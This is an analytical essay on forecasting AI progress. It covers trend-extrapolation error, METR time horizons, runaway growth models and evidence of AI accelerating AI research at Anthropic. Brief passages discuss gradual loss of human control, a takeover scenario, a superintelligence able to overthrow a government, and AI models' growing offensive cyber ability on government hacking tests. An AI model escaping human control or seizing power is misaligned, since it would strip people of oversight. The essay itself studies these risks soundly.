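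But that last figure rose sharply when GPT-5 began choosing the type of model automatically. Some delays that seem to be caused by slow human habits may be caused by faults in a product, which a company can fix quickly. Laws and large organisations are probably harder to change.

### A sharp end to a gradual process

A gradual process can also end suddenly. Kulveit and colleagues cite the philosopher Atoosa Kasirzadeh, who describes small harms from AI weakening society until a triggering event causes an irreversible collapse. *Dimensional Characterization and Pathway Modeling for Catastrophic AI Risks* (2025) describes gradual loss of control in much the same way. Kulveit and colleagues also include a simplified economic projection in which wages rise while AI takes over more tasks, then collapse shortly before automation is complete.

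There could be a definite point of no return even without a visible collapse. Suppose a country hands its food distribution to AI and keeps enough food in reserve for six months. In 2030, retraining people to run the system would take three months, but it takes a month longer each year as experienced staff leave. By 2034 it would take seven months, and the country could no longer switch the AI off without running out of food before people were ready to take over.

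The country would pass that point in about 2033, and nothing visible would happen that year. Officials who tracked both the reserve and the retraining time could predict the date fairly well, and could postpone it by storing more food or keeping trained staff. Most forms of dependence are harder to measure. Kulveit and colleagues list the search for such tipping points as an open research question.

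### What would favour each side

Test scores alone can't settle this disagreement. Narayanan and Kapoor write that neither a disappointing model nor a breakthrough should change anyone's opinion of their argument, because it concerns the delay between AI gaining an ability and that ability having an effect. They plan to track when AI agents become capable enough to transform particular fields, which would make the delay measurable. Their argument would gain support if companies took ten or more years to reorganise after AI could do their work reliably. A sharp rise in productivity across several industries within a year or two would be strong evidence against it.

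The most useful evidence about control would be how often people overrule AI systems and whether they can still manage without them. If human influence declined slowly in many places, and people could still take decisions back, that would support the view that a loss of control would have no particular date. If a government tried to take back an important function and couldn't, that would suggest it had passed a definite point of no return.

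Narayanan and Kapoor also accept that they are more likely to be wrong if AI becomes able to improve itself repeatedly. Very fast progress would bring the dates based on different definitions closer together. In the imagined history near the start, 13 years separate the automation of programming from a visible takeover. If everything in between happened ten times faster, the gap would be about 16 months.

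## How quickly errors grow when a trend is extended

When a forecaster dates a milestone by extending a trend, the likely error depends on how steady such trends usually are and how far away the milestone is. Measurements of AI cover too few years to show this on their own, but records for other technologies go back decades.

### A test on 53 technologies

For *How predictable is technological progress?* (2015), Farmer and Lafond collected cost records for 66 technologies. They dropped the 13 whose costs had not clearly fallen, including nuclear power and petrol. The remaining 53 ranged from transistors and solar panels to polyester and Japanese beer.

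Most earlier researchers had drawn a straight line through the logarithm of a technology's cost and treated each year's departure from the line as temporary. Farmer and Lafond used a random walk with drift instead:

log of this year's cost = log of last year's cost + drift + shock

The drift is the average yearly change, and the shock is a random amount that differs from year to year. Shocks in this model are permanent, so if solar panels turn out 20 percent cheaper than expected one year, the forecast for every later year also falls by 20 percent.

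To test the model, they made forecasts from past dates as if they didn't know what came next. For each starting year they took the five most recent yearly changes in cost, extended the average and compared the result with what happened. This gave 6,391 forecasts, reaching up to 20 years ahead. If s is the typical size of a shock, the model predicts that a forecast T years ahead from m years of data will have an error with

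variance = s²(T + T²/m)

The first term comes from noise, which accumulates as each year adds another shock. The typical error from noise grows with the square root of T, so it doubles when the forecast is four times as distant. The second term comes from error in the estimated slope. An average of m noisy changes is typically wrong by s/√m a year, and this error repeats every year, so it grows in proportion to T. The two terms are equal when T equals m. With five years of data, the slope therefore becomes the larger source of error after five years.

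The errors grew with the length of the forecast much as the formula predicts, but squared errors were about twice as large as expected, so the typical error was about 1.4 times as large. Farmer and Lafond could explain the difference by assuming that good and bad years tend to come in runs. Over the longest periods, progress was also slightly slower than forecast.

This is encouraging for people who extend trends. Some of the 53 technologies did change slope, and the measured errors include those that resulted. Forecasts also became more accurate as the researchers used more years of data, up to 16. If slopes had changed often, the older data would have made the forecasts worse.

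However, the test was easier than real forecasting, because Farmer and Lafond used the full records to decide which technologies were improving. A forecaster in 1970 could not have known which trends would continue. Their records also measure cost, not ability, and none of the costs fell as fast as METR's time horizons have risen. The cost of DNA sequencing came closest, halving about every ten months.

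Extrapolating from a measure of activity instead of from time may not make forecasts much more accurate. *How well do experience curves predict technological progress?* (2017) compared forecasts based on time with forecasts based on cumulative production, and the two usually erred in the same direction and by similar amounts. The same might be true of AI forecasts that use effective compute instead of time, but nobody has run the equivalent test.

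### From an error in ability to an error in the date

Suppose a threshold is D doublings away, ability grows by u doublings a year, and yearly shocks have a typical size of s doublings. If the forecaster knows u, a standard result for random walks gives

average wait = D/u

variance of the wait = Ds²/u³

Over D/u years, the shocks add up to a typical error of s√(D/u) doublings. Dividing this by u gives the error in years, and squaring that gives the variance.

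METR measured Claude Opus 4.6's time horizon at about 12 hours, which is 7.4 doublings short of a work-year. At METR's middle rate of one doubling every 131 days, u is 2.8 doublings a year. If s is 1, the average wait is 2.6 years, with a standard deviation of 0.6 years. Counting from February 2026, the 80 percent interval runs from early 2028 to mid-2029.

The u³ in the formula means that fast trends give much more precise dates than slow ones. Farmer and Lafond imagine a competitor to solar panels that starts at a third of their price and never gets cheaper. Solar prices had been falling by about 10 percent a year, so solar would catch up after 11 years on average. With shocks of about 15 percent a year, that date would have a standard deviation of five years.

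The next table also includes error in the slope, assuming three years of data (roughly the length of the faster AI trend), s = 1 and u = 2.8.

| Years ahead | Variance from noise | Variance from slope | Typical error in doublings | Ability wrong by a factor of | Date wrong by |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 0.3 | 1.2 | 2 | 5 months |
| 3 | 3 | 3 | 2.4 | 5 | 10 months |
| 5 | 5 | 8.3 | 3.7 | 13 | 16 months |
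| 10 | 10 | 33.3 | 6.6 | 96 | 28 months |

A ten-year forecast could be wrong about ability by a factor of nearly a hundred and miss the date by only a little over two years. But the table assumes that the true slope never changes, so it covers only the error in measuring that slope.

Forecasters' disagreement about the slope shifts the predicted date by more than this measurement error does. METR's three doubling times of 89, 131 and 196 days put the same threshold 1.8, 2.6 and 4.0 years away. That 2.2-year range is wider than the interval of about a year and a half that noise alone produces.

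The comparison assumes that s is about 1. The horizons of Claude 3.7 Sonnet, GPT-5, Claude Opus 4.5 and Claude Opus 4.6 imply a value close to 1, but three steps between four models are too few to measure noise well. Farmer and Lafond found that faster-improving technologies also had larger shocks. Extending their two fitted curves to a trend as fast as METR's gives values of 1.2 and 2.1 for s. At 2.1, the standard deviation would double to about 1.2 years, and noise would matter at least as much as the choice between those three slopes.

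### A slope that might fall to zero

The wait is D divided by the slope u, so errors in u matter most when u is small. Halving the slope from 2.8 doublings a year to 1.4 adds 2.6 years to the wait, and cutting it from 2.8 to 0.28 adds 24 years. If the slope is zero, the horizon could reach a work-year only if random shocks happened to raise it that far. With s at 1, the chance of that would take 120 years to reach 50 percent, and the average wait would be infinite.

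Even a modest chance that growth stops gives the forecast a very long tail. If a forecaster sees an 80 percent chance that the horizon keeps growing at METR's middle rate and a 20 percent chance that growth stops now, the median wait rises only from 2.6 years to 2.8, but the 90th percentile rises from 3.4 years to 120.

A complete stop is an extreme case, but limits on money, electricity and chips could slow the growth of computing power by around 2030. A forecaster who takes that possibility seriously can give an early median and an 80 percent interval that spans most of a century, as Lifland does, because the median mostly reflects what happens if the trend continues and the upper end reflects what happens if it doesn't.

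### AI trends that changed slope

The clearest change in AI trends so far has been towards faster progress. Epoch AI's *AI capabilities progress has sped up* covers 149 models released between December 2021 and December 2025, scored on the group's index of many benchmarks. The researchers fitted two connected straight lines to the scores of the 17 models that set a new record. In the best fit, the lines meet on 8 April 2024, when growth rises from about 8 points a year to about 15.

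The speed-up is probably real, but its size and date are uncertain. When the researchers repeated the analysis on random resamples of the data, two lines fit better than one in 80 to 90 percent of the resamples, depending on how heavily they penalised the extra complexity. The 90 percent interval runs from 1.3-fold to 3.1-fold for the speed-up and from March 2023 to August 2024 for the turning point.

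Epoch AI's *Have AI Capabilities Accelerated?* (2026) used a stricter test, fitting eight kinds of curve to early data and checking how well each predicted later results. Progress had sped up on the index, on METR's time horizons and on a set of mathematics tests. It had not sped up on WeirdML, a test in which models get five attempts to submit working code and can't use outside tools, though the WeirdML data covered only about a year before the suspected change.

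On the three measures that sped up, the best fit was one straight line for reasoning models, which work through a problem at length before answering, and another for all other models. The reasoning models started higher and improved two to three times faster. Several curves that keep getting steeper fit nearly as well, so we can't tell from the data which kind of growth to extend. Epoch AI later found, with data into the summer of 2026, that the best score has risen by a steady 14 points a year since September 2024. This is evidence against a further speed-up so far, at least on this index.

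#### Hacking tests at the UK AI Security Institute

The UK government's AI Security Institute measures time horizons for hacking tasks, and its estimates changed even faster. In November 2025 it estimated that the length of task AI could complete was doubling every eight months. By February 2026 it had cut the figure to 4.7 months, according to its *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?* Two newer models, Claude Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5, then performed well above both trends. Lyptus Research, an AI safety firm, found a similar change. Its doubling time was 9.8 months since 2019 but 5.7 months since 2024, according to The Decoder's *AI offensive cyber capabilities are doubling every six months, safety researchers find*.

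Claude Sonnet 4.5, released in September 2025, could complete 16-minute hacking tasks 80 percent of the time. Reaching eight hours would take 4.9 doublings, which would happen in early 2029 at the November rate and in September 2027 at the February rate. By May 2026, Claude Mythos Preview was completing all six of the institute's tasks that take experts eight hours or more, on every attempt. Six tasks can't establish an exact horizon, but if Mythos Preview's was at least eight hours, the date based on the November rate was more than two and a half years too late.

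Some of that error may come from the test. The institute had timed experts on only a little over a third of its tasks and estimated the times for the rest. Its longest task took 12 hours, so it could not tell how far the newest models had exceeded the trend. Leaving out any single model kept the 4.7-month figure between 4.1 and 5.0 months, which shows that a trend can fit past models closely and still fail to predict the next one.

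In December 2026, GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra broke into the institute's hardest simulated network in every run they completed. Engadget's *OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra cracks UK's hardest cybersecurity test in five hours* reports that the institute had predicted no model released in 2026 would manage it. GPT-5.6 Sol, released in July, had failed every attempt. These results can't be used to calculate a new growth rate, because a fairly small gain in ability can turn consistent failure into consistent success on a single test. The Jakarta Post's *OpenAI models crack 'hardest' UK cybersecurity test* (2026) quotes the institute as seeing "no evidence" that the acceleration will slow down, but the institute's earlier data had shown no sign that the acceleration was coming either.

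### Could anyone have known in early 2025?

Todd writes that he chose rates between the old trend and the faster one because it was unclear in early 2025 which would hold. Epoch AI's index shows how hard the choice was. The best model at the start of 2025 was OpenAI's o1, with a score of 142.7. This table extends that score to June 2026 at rates a forecaster could have calculated at the time from the models already released.

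| Rate extended from o1 | Points a year | Forecast for June 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Average since March 2023 | 9 | 156 |
| Average since April 2024 | 22 | 175 |
| Halfway between | 16 | 166 |

The best score in June 2026 was 162.5. The faster trend lasted, but extending the most recent rate would have given a less accurate forecast than extending the older one. Reasoning models had brought a one-time jump as well as a steeper slope, and eight months of data were too little to distinguish the two. Todd's compromise, halfway between the two forecasts, was the most accurate of the three. It did worse on individual benchmarks, partly because, as he admits, he had misjudged how scores rise on them. Going from 2 to 4 percent can take as much progress as going from 10 to 20 percent.

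Farmer and Lafond's forecasts improved with more years of data, which would have been a reason to use the older rate. Using more years works well when slopes rarely change. After a real change, the older data make the forecast worse, and a forecaster has to recognise the change while there is still little evidence of it.

Knowing why the trend sped up would have helped, but people still disagree about the cause. The obvious explanation is reasoning models, the first of which, o1-preview, was released by OpenAI in September 2024. The forum post *I'm confused by the change in the METR trend* points out that METR's faster trend seems to have begun in February or March of that year, and that it includes several earlier models without built-in reasoning. Epoch AI's analysis of METR's data puts the change in October.

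A forecaster in early 2025 could still have had good reasons to bet on the faster trend. Todd argued that March that four sources of progress, including reinforcement learning and giving models more computation while they answer, would keep working until 2028, and so far they have. But a forecaster couldn't tell from this argument how fast progress would be. Nobody had enough evidence to know that the faster trend would last, though giving it at least an even chance would have been reasonable.

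### What would settle it

More measurements would eventually identify the current slope, but perhaps only after AI had reached a time horizon of one work-year. After m years of data, the slope is typically uncertain by s/√m. If s is 1, it takes about 2.3 years of data to distinguish a doubling time of 89 days from one of 131 days with reasonable confidence, and 4.7 years to distinguish 131 days from 196. With a doubling time of 89 days, AI would go from a 12-hour horizon to a work-year in 1.8 years.

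Researchers could learn sooner how often AI trends change by repeating Farmer and Lafond's test on many measures of AI ability, including some that later stopped improving. They would make each forecast using only the results available at the time. Epoch AI's test of eight curves is a start, but it covers only four measures and looks no more than a year ahead. Forecasters could use the rate of slope changes measured in a larger test to calculate their intervals. That test would still cover only a few years of almost continuous growth in companies' AI spending, so it would provide little evidence about what happens when spending levels off.

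The three measures that sped up mostly cover programming and mathematics, where a computer can check answers automatically, so developers can train models on huge numbers of problems. If that explains the speed-up, progress on work that is hard to check should have stayed close to its old rate. Researchers could find out now by building long-running tests of such work. If it has, forecasters could use the faster slope to date automated programming, but would need a slower one for AI that makes good research or political decisions.

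## Whether jumps and runaway growth defeat extrapolation

Anyone who extends a trend assumes that future growth will resemble past growth. That assumption could fail if a single invention carried AI past several milestones at once. It could also fail if AI improved itself, so that progress kept accelerating and past rates became a poor guide to the next year. There is historical evidence to examine for both possibilities, since other technologies have advanced in sudden jumps and researchers have fitted runaway growth curves to population and economic output.

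### How often technology jumps

In 2020 AI Impacts published a study of discontinuities in 38 technological trends. The researchers collected examples of sudden progress that people had suggested to them and looked for measures with long records, such as the height of the tallest structure or the time it took to send a message across the Atlantic. They fitted a straight line or an exponential curve to the data before each suspected jump and worked out how long the earlier trend would have taken to produce the same gain. For an exponential trend the size of the jump is

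years = log(actual value / expected value) / log(yearly growth factor)

If a measure has been growing by 2 percent a year and a new machine is twice as good as expected, the jump equals 35 years of progress at the earlier rate (log 2 / log 1.02). On a trend that grows by 40 percent a year, the same doubling equals only about two years of progress.

Twenty of the 38 trends contained a jump of at least ten years, and 15 contained one of at least 100 years. Ten events produced a jump of more than 100 years that held up under different interpretations of the earlier data. They include the first transatlantic telegraph cable, the George Washington Bridge and the first intercontinental ballistic missile.

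Nuclear weapons are the best-known case of a technological jump. Chemists had been improving explosives for centuries by the Second World War, and the best were still less than twice as powerful as TNT by weight. The Hiroshima bomb weighed about 4.4 tonnes and exploded with the force of some 15,000 tonnes of TNT, or about 3,400 times its own weight. AI Impacts estimated that this jump equalled roughly 7,000 years of progress at the earlier rate. It found no clear jump in explosive power per dollar, because the first bombs were so expensive.

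AI Impacts chose most of these trends because somebody suspected a jump, so 15 out of 38 is closer to an upper limit than to the rate for technology in general. People also tend to pick the measure after the event. For example, explosive power per kilogram became interesting largely because of the atomic bomb. If the average record covers a century, ten large jumps in 38 trends is one for every 380 years of data, or about a 1.3 percent chance of such a jump in a given trend in any five years. The chance should be lower for a trend that nobody suspected of jumping.

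That low rate offers limited reassurance about AI, because AI Impacts counted only jumps of at least ten years. At METR's middle rate, a doubling every 131 days, a model that raised the time horizon from 12 hours to a full work-year in one step would make a jump of only 2.6 years, but the automated coder might still arrive years early. In computer chess, AI Impacts found no jump of ten years between 1984 and 2018, but it found one of about four years in 2008. The useful base rate would be how often fast-moving trends jump by two or three years, which the study wasn't designed to measure.

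A jump can also break a trend without surprising people who know the plans. The George Washington Bridge had a main span of 1,067 metres, almost twice the previous record, but its builders had started work four years before it opened. General Groves likewise knew roughly when the first uranium bomb would be ready. But nobody predicted the 1986 and 1987 jump in superconductors, which are materials that carry electricity without resistance. Since 1911, physicists had raised the highest temperature at which one worked by about a third of a degree a year. Within two years, that record rose from 23 to 93 degrees above absolute zero. Companies plan large training runs well in advance, so insiders could foresee a jump that came from one, but a jump that came from a new idea would be harder to foresee, as it was with superconductors.

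### Christiano against Yudkowsky

Paul Christiano argued in a 2018 essay, *Takeoff Speeds*, that AI probably wouldn't improve in a sudden jump. He reasoned that before anyone builds an AI system that can transform the world, someone will build a slightly worse one that already has large effects. Many companies want those effects, so they are unlikely to leave an easy, enormous improvement unmade. He expected world output to double over some four-year period before it first doubled within a single year. A four-year doubling means growth of 19 percent a year, compared with about 3 percent now, so people would notice it.

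Eliezer Yudkowsky disputed this in a 2021 exchange with Christiano. He argued that our ancestors' brains grew gradually but the results were not gradual, since chimpanzees have almost no technology and humans have been to the moon. A small improvement past some threshold could therefore matter far more than all the improvements before it. Christiano replied that evolution had not been selecting for the ability to invent technology, so it could happen upon a large gain that had long been available, whereas AI companies are looking for such gains as hard as they can.

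They disagree mainly about whether AI research could still find a very large improvement that takes few resources. So far the measurements fit Christiano's view better, since AI progress has been fairly smooth, even with the step up from reasoning models.

But smooth progress can be fast. By November 2026 Christiano saw a one in three chance that, unless developers slowed down, a superintelligence powerful enough to overthrow the government would exist within a year. That figure comes from Patel, who interviewed him on his podcast and is quoted by Mowshowitz in *On Dwarkesh Patel's November 2026 Podcast With Paul Christiano*. Christiano had once expected world output to double over four years as a warning before AI became that powerful. Output was still growing at its usual rate, so he now saw a substantial chance that AI would become that powerful without the warning. His reason was that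 AI was about to automate AI research, as Christiano and Wiblin (2026) explain in *One of AI's most careful thinkers finally sounds the alarm*. AI progress could then speed itself up without a jump.

### Growth that reaches infinity

When a quantity grows exponentially, its growth rate stays the same however large it gets. Suppose instead that the growth rate rises with size:

dY/dt = aY^(1+b)

Here Y is the quantity, a and b are positive constants, and the growth rate is aYᵇ. Dividing both sides by Y^(1+b) and integrating from the present value Y₀ gives

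1/Yᵇ = 1/Y₀ᵇ − abt

The right-hand side shrinks steadily and reaches zero at a definite time, when Y must be infinite. If g is the present growth rate, aY₀ᵇ, that time is

T = 1/(bg)

An economy that now grows by 3 percent a year would reach infinity in 33 years if b were 1, in 67 years if b were 0.5 and in 333 years if b were 0.1. If b is zero, growth is exponential and the economy never reaches infinity. AI 2027's forecast for time horizons used a curve of the same general kind as those with b above zero.

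#### Friday 13 November 2026

In 1960 Heinz von Foerster, Patricia Mora and Lawrence Amiot of the University of Illinois published the most famous forecast based on this equation. Their article in *Science* was called "Doomsday: Friday, 13 November, A.D. 2026", and the date was also von Foerster's birthday. They took two dozen estimates of world population over almost two thousand years and fitted the formula

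N = 1.79 × 10¹¹ / (2026.87 − t)^0.99

where N is the number of people and t is the year. The formula corresponds to a b of about 1.01, so each doubling of the population also doubled its growth rate. They explained this by cooperation. In most species a larger population means more competition for food, but people can share inventions that help everyone survive, so more people meant faster growth. They put the uncertainty in the date at five and a half years either way.

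| Year | Population by the formula | Actual population |
|---|---|---|
| 1960 | 2.8 billion | 3.0 billion |
| 1975 | 3.6 billion | 4.1 billion |
| 1990 | 5.0 billion | 5.3 billion |
| 2000 | 6.9 billion | 6.1 billion |
| 2010 | 10.9 billion | 7.0 billion |
| 2020 | 27 billion | 7.8 billion |

For more than thirty years the forecast looked too low. In 1975 there were half a billion more people than it predicted, so anyone checking it then would have trusted it more. But the growth rate had already peaked in the 1960s, at a little over 2 percent a year. As people became richer, better educated and more confident that their children would survive, they had fewer children. Inventions still kept people alive but no longer sped up population growth. On the predicted Friday, the world had about 8.3 billion people.

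The formula fit past population growth well, but the fit could not show how long the cause of the growth would last. Women can have only so many children, and without immigration a population can hardly grow by more than about 4 percent a year. The formula's growth rate is 0.99 divided by the years remaining until doomsday, so it passed 4 percent in 2002. A reader in 1960 could have worked out that the curve would fail at least 24 years before doomsday.

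#### Roodman's economy

In 2020 David Roodman fitted a similar equation to gross world product, the total value of everything people produce, from 10,000 BCE to 2019. He added random shocks, such as wars and plagues, so his model gives a range of dates for when output becomes infinite. The median date is 2047.

Roodman took the infinity as a sign that the long-run pattern is unstable, not as a literal prediction, and he showed that adding natural resources to the model could make output collapse instead. His date also depends on ancient growth rather than recent growth. If b is exactly one half, which is close to his estimate, the economy would already have to be growing by 7 percent a year to reach infinity in 2047. That is more than twice the true rate. At 3 percent, the simple formula puts infinity in 2086.

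His model fails in the recent past for much the same reason as von Foerster's. Through most of history, more output fed more people, some of whom had ideas that raised output further. Richer people now have fewer children, which breaks this feedback. AI could restore it, because companies can spend extra income on more computers, which can do research.

### The returns to AI research

Whether research by AI would lead to runaway growth depends on a quantity economists call r, the number of times the efficiency of AI software doubles when total research effort to date doubles. If total effort has been doubling every 12 months and efficiency every nine, r is 12/9, or about 1.33.

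Suppose AI does all the research on a fixed stock of computers. Software that is twice as efficient then lets the company run twice as many AI researchers. If S is the efficiency of the software and R is all research so far,

S = Rʳ and dR/dt = cS

for some constant c. Combining them gives dS/dt proportional to S^(2 − 1/r), which is the runaway equation with b = 1 − 1/r. When r is above 1, b is positive and each doubling takes less time than the last. When r is below 1, ideas get harder to find faster than new AI researchers arrive, and each doubling takes longer. The table assumes that the first doubling takes four months.

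| r | Each doubling, compared with the last | Time to improve 1,000-fold | Time to improve a million-fold |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.6 | 59% longer | 57 years | 5,900 years |
| 0.8 | 19% longer | 8 years | 55 years |
| 1.0 | the same | 3.3 years | 6.7 years |
| 1.2 | 11% shorter | 2.1 years | 2.8 years |
| 2.0 | 29% shorter | 13 months | 14 months |

A small difference in r is hard to see in the first few doublings, but it eventually determines whether further progress takes decades or months. Yudkowsky has long compared this to the first nuclear reactor, where the reaction would grow or die out depending on whether each generation of neutrons was slightly larger or smaller than the last. When each neutron produced an average of 1.0006 new ones, the reaction doubled about every two minutes.

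Estimates of r fall on both sides of 1. Researchers at Epoch AI found a value a little below 1 for the chess program Stockfish and higher values for some other kinds of software. In 2025, Tom Davidson and colleagues at Forethought used a central estimate of about 1.2, with a range from 0.4 to 3.6. They gave about a 60 percent chance that full automation of AI research would produce more than three years of progress in one year, and about a 20 percent chance that it would produce more than ten. Even runaway growth would eventually stop, and they guessed that software could improve by between six and 16 factors of ten before reaching its limits.

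Davidson had earlier built a broader model, which Crox later updated. It models the growth of spending, chips and algorithms, with AI gradually speeding up research as it takes over more tasks. He defined takeoff as the time between AI that could readily do 20 percent of cognitive tasks, weighted by economic value, and AI that could do all of them. If the second system needs 10,000 times more effective compute than the first, ordinary growth of 15-fold a year would provide it in 3.4 years, and automation would shorten that time. In 2023 he gave a 10 percent chance that takeoff would last less than three months, 25 percent for less than a year, 50 percent for less than three years and 80 percent for less than ten.

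These forecasts give a duration, so a forecaster must add a start date to predict when it ends. They also rest heavily on judgement. But the model improves on von Foerster's fit in one respect, because each link in the loop is a separate assumption that someone can check.

### The compute bottleneck

Sceptics object that researchers have to test their ideas on computers, and automating research doesn't create more computers. If past progress came equally from more researchers and more experiments, a measured r of 1.2 would fall to 0.6 once only the number of researchers was growing.

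How tight this limit is depends on whether extra thought can replace experiments. In one common model, progress is proportional to the square root of labour times compute, so a hundred times more labour makes research ten times faster. In a stricter one, progress follows their harmonic mean,

speed = 2 / (1/labour + 1/compute)

and with compute fixed at 1, even infinite labour only doubles the speed.

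In 2025 the economists Parker Whitfill and Cheryl Wu used spending data from four AI companies to estimate how easily labour can replace compute in AI research. Under one set of assumptions, labour replaced compute easily. When they allowed for the rising cost of experiments at the scale of the largest models, it hardly replaced compute. With so few companies and years of data, whether the results support or rule out runaway growth depends on the assumptions.

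People can become a bottleneck too. Commenters on a model of Anthropic's researcher productivity by METR's Kwa considered a simple case where researchers spend half their time coding and need a fixed amount of other work for each piece of code. Their output can then at most double, however fast AI writes code. If output rises much more than that, either the other work has sped up or people are writing code they wouldn't have bothered with before. One commenter gave an example of the second possibility, saying their team could test more product ideas than before but found good ones about as often.

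The usual reply is that researchers can adapt by running smaller experiments, choosing them more carefully, stopping failures earlier and finding algorithms that reduce the compute each test needs. These are good reasons to doubt the strict limit, but nobody knows how much compute they can save when the final test of an idea is whether it works in a very large model.

### What METR found at Anthropic

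Until 2026 the argument about AI automating AI research was mostly theoretical. From August to October that year, METR's researchers worked inside Anthropic, where they had access to training records and test scores of unreleased models and conducted about 15 interviews with key staff. On 5 November they published *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026*.

Mowshowitz's *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* quotes the finding that Anthropic was improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as between March 2024 and October 2025. The researchers who made this estimate would not have been surprised by a true figure of 1.3 or 3. Anthropic's version of Epoch AI's index gave 1.9, with a 95 percent confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8. Faster growth in training compute did not cause the speed-up. According to Infobae's *Anthropic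 no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026), METR attributed about 80 percent of the current speed-up to the use of AI but said this number was very uncertain.

This finding seems to conflict with Epoch AI's public index, which has grown at a steady rate since September 2024. The difference comes largely from which models are counted. Mowshowitz notes that, with public models alone, someone could argue that Claude Mythos Preview was a one-time jump that left the growth rate unchanged. That argument is hard to defend once unreleased models are included. Three of these finished training between July and October, according to The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?* The evidence for acceleration therefore depends on a few recent models that outsiders can't test.

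Outsiders can't check most of the other evidence either. Anthropic removed the majority of what METR had found most informative, saying it could help other developers go faster. Sam McCandlish, an Anthropic co-founder, accepted that this made the work harder to check. He agreed with many of the conclusions but said it was "hard to say exactly how much" AI was speeding up research, according to KSL's *Anthropic rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls, research group says*. ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026) reports that he also pointed out that METR did not think AI could yet make the most important contributions to training on its own.

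METR gave reasons why the figure of two could be too high or too low. The index covers tasks that are easy to check, so it could exaggerate the improvement in AI's general ability, and progress before October 2025 might have been unusually slow. But the acceleration could grow as AI takes over more of the research. METR saw no bottleneck likely to stop further progress within 12 months, but it had little confidence in that conclusion, and its view of the bottlenecks had changed several times during the work.

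Staff surveys produced much larger numbers. Anthropic's employees estimated in informal polls that the best internal model made them about 12 times as productive, double what they had reported with Claude Mythos 5 a few months earlier. METR treated these polls as very weak evidence. In its review of Anthropic's February risk report, METR (2026) had already criticised an earlier survey for its small sample and wording, and found that the company had counted a missing answer as a "no". In a 2025 experiment by METR, experienced programmers thought AI had made them about 20 percent faster when it had made them 19 percent slower. The tools have improved greatly since then, but people may be no better at judging their own speed.

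#### From twice the progress to ten times the labour

In *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now* (2026), Cotra argues in three steps that doubling overall progress requires far more than doubling the speed of researchers. Cotra, who produced the biological-anchors forecast, now works at METR but didn't see the unredacted report.

Overall progress comes from better software and more training compute. If each contributed half before and compute keeps growing at its old rate, software must improve three times as fast for overall progress to double its pace. Cotra uses a range of two to three. Researchers' labour is only one input to better software, and under the square-root model it must grow by the square of the software speedup, or four to nine times. Faster research also uses up the easy ideas sooner, so sustaining the pace takes even more labour. Cotra estimates that labour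 must grow roughly tenfold in total, with wide uncertainty.

That is close to the 12 times that staff reported, but the agreement is weak evidence, because METR gives the polls so little weight and the calculation depends on the model of bottlenecks. The strictest sceptics hold that labour could never more than double the speed of software research. If they accept METR's finding that the speed tripled, they have to explain the rest of the increase by something else, such as more compute for experiments.

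Anthropic sets its threshold for "dramatically accelerated progress" at roughly twice the fastest sustained rate before AI contributed much. It said in its stock-market filing that it might reach the threshold imminently, and Cotra thinks it already has. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR judged the risk of catastrophe from Anthropic's July models to be low but thought the models might already have crossed an early warning threshold.

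### The same speed-up, three dates

Progress at twice the old speed is compatible with very different futures. Suppose that in October 2026 a milestone is ten years away at the old rate. If the speed-up fades, the milestone arrives in 2036. If the speed stays at twice the old rate, it arrives in 2031. If every two years' worth of progress doubles the speed again, the first two years' worth takes six months, the next takes three, and the milestone arrives in autumn 2027. Mowshowitz writes in his survey of recent forecasts that small changes in acceleration can change the date dramatically.

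The third case is runaway growth in its simplest form. Cotra writes in a headline that a naive extrapolation of compounding acceleration implies superintelligence within a year. This extrapolation should be tested in the same way as von Foerster's curve. In the invented case, the fifth doubling of speed would have to deliver two years of progress in under two weeks. Unless companies could train and test large models that quickly, or improve them without retraining, growth would slow before then. A limit that late might make little difference to the date, since most of the progress would already have happened.

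Other forecasters reached early dates by different routes. Todd extended Anthropic's figures on how much of its research Claude leads, and found that Claude would lead the company's research by mid-2027 and might do nearly all of it by the end of that year. Patel, who had thought superintelligence was most of a decade away, now expects it by 2030 (*The avalanche that hit math is coming for AI development*, 2026). He argues that AI improves fastest where results are easy to verify, as he thinks they are in much of AI research. One reader objected that he used AI at work every day and saw no sign of this. In *Responding to objections to recursive self-improvement* (2026), Patel agrees that AI's poor ability to learn on the job makes it less useful in ordinary work.

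#### Kokotajlo and Erdil

Later that month Patel recorded a conversation between Daniel Kokotajlo and Ege Erdil, two forecasters whose views had differed widely. Patel's earlier interview with Erdil and his colleague Tamay Besiroglu had opened with the view that AGI was still three decades away. Erdil had also argued in 2025 that most of AI's economic value would come from automating ordinary jobs rather than research, partly because research needs compute and data as well as thought.

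In *AI researchers debate what we should do next*, Patel (2026) expected Erdil and Kokotajlo to debate but found that they agreed on a lot. They differed mainly on the chance that an intelligence explosion would produce AI more competent than any human expert before 2029, which Erdil put at about 20 percent and Kokotajlo at more than 50 percent. If the risk is spread evenly over the 25 months that remained, those figures are hazard rates of about 10 percent a year for Erdil and at least 28 percent for Kokotajlo.

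Their central dates are much further apart than those probabilities suggest. Kokotajlo expected superintelligence in 2027, while Erdil's median for full automation was 2040. A gap like this would be expected if both thought the research loop might run away but disagreed about how likely that was. Someone who thinks a runaway is more likely than not has a median date during the explosion, while someone who gives it a 20 percent chance has a median in the slower scenario where it doesn't happen. A small piece of evidence could therefore move either median by a decade. The two men agreed that even the lower probability called for a serious plan.

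Erdil also predicted that in 2027 AI would be able to beat any video game sold on Steam and control robots doing simple physical tasks, such as folding laundry, at about human speed. These predictions will help test his judgement of AI's general progress. They won't do much to settle whether AI research will enter runaway growth, because AI could improve at games and laundry at a steady pace.

### What measurement would settle it

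The most important number is r with the compute for experiments held fixed. AI companies could estimate it from records they already keep, by comparing each month's gain in software efficiency with the total research effort by people and AI, and separating out the effect of extra experiments. The hardest part is measuring AI's contribution without asking staff to guess. A company could randomly assign its best internal model to some research teams and an older one to others, give all the teams equal computing budgets, and compare how many of their ideas still worked in large models.

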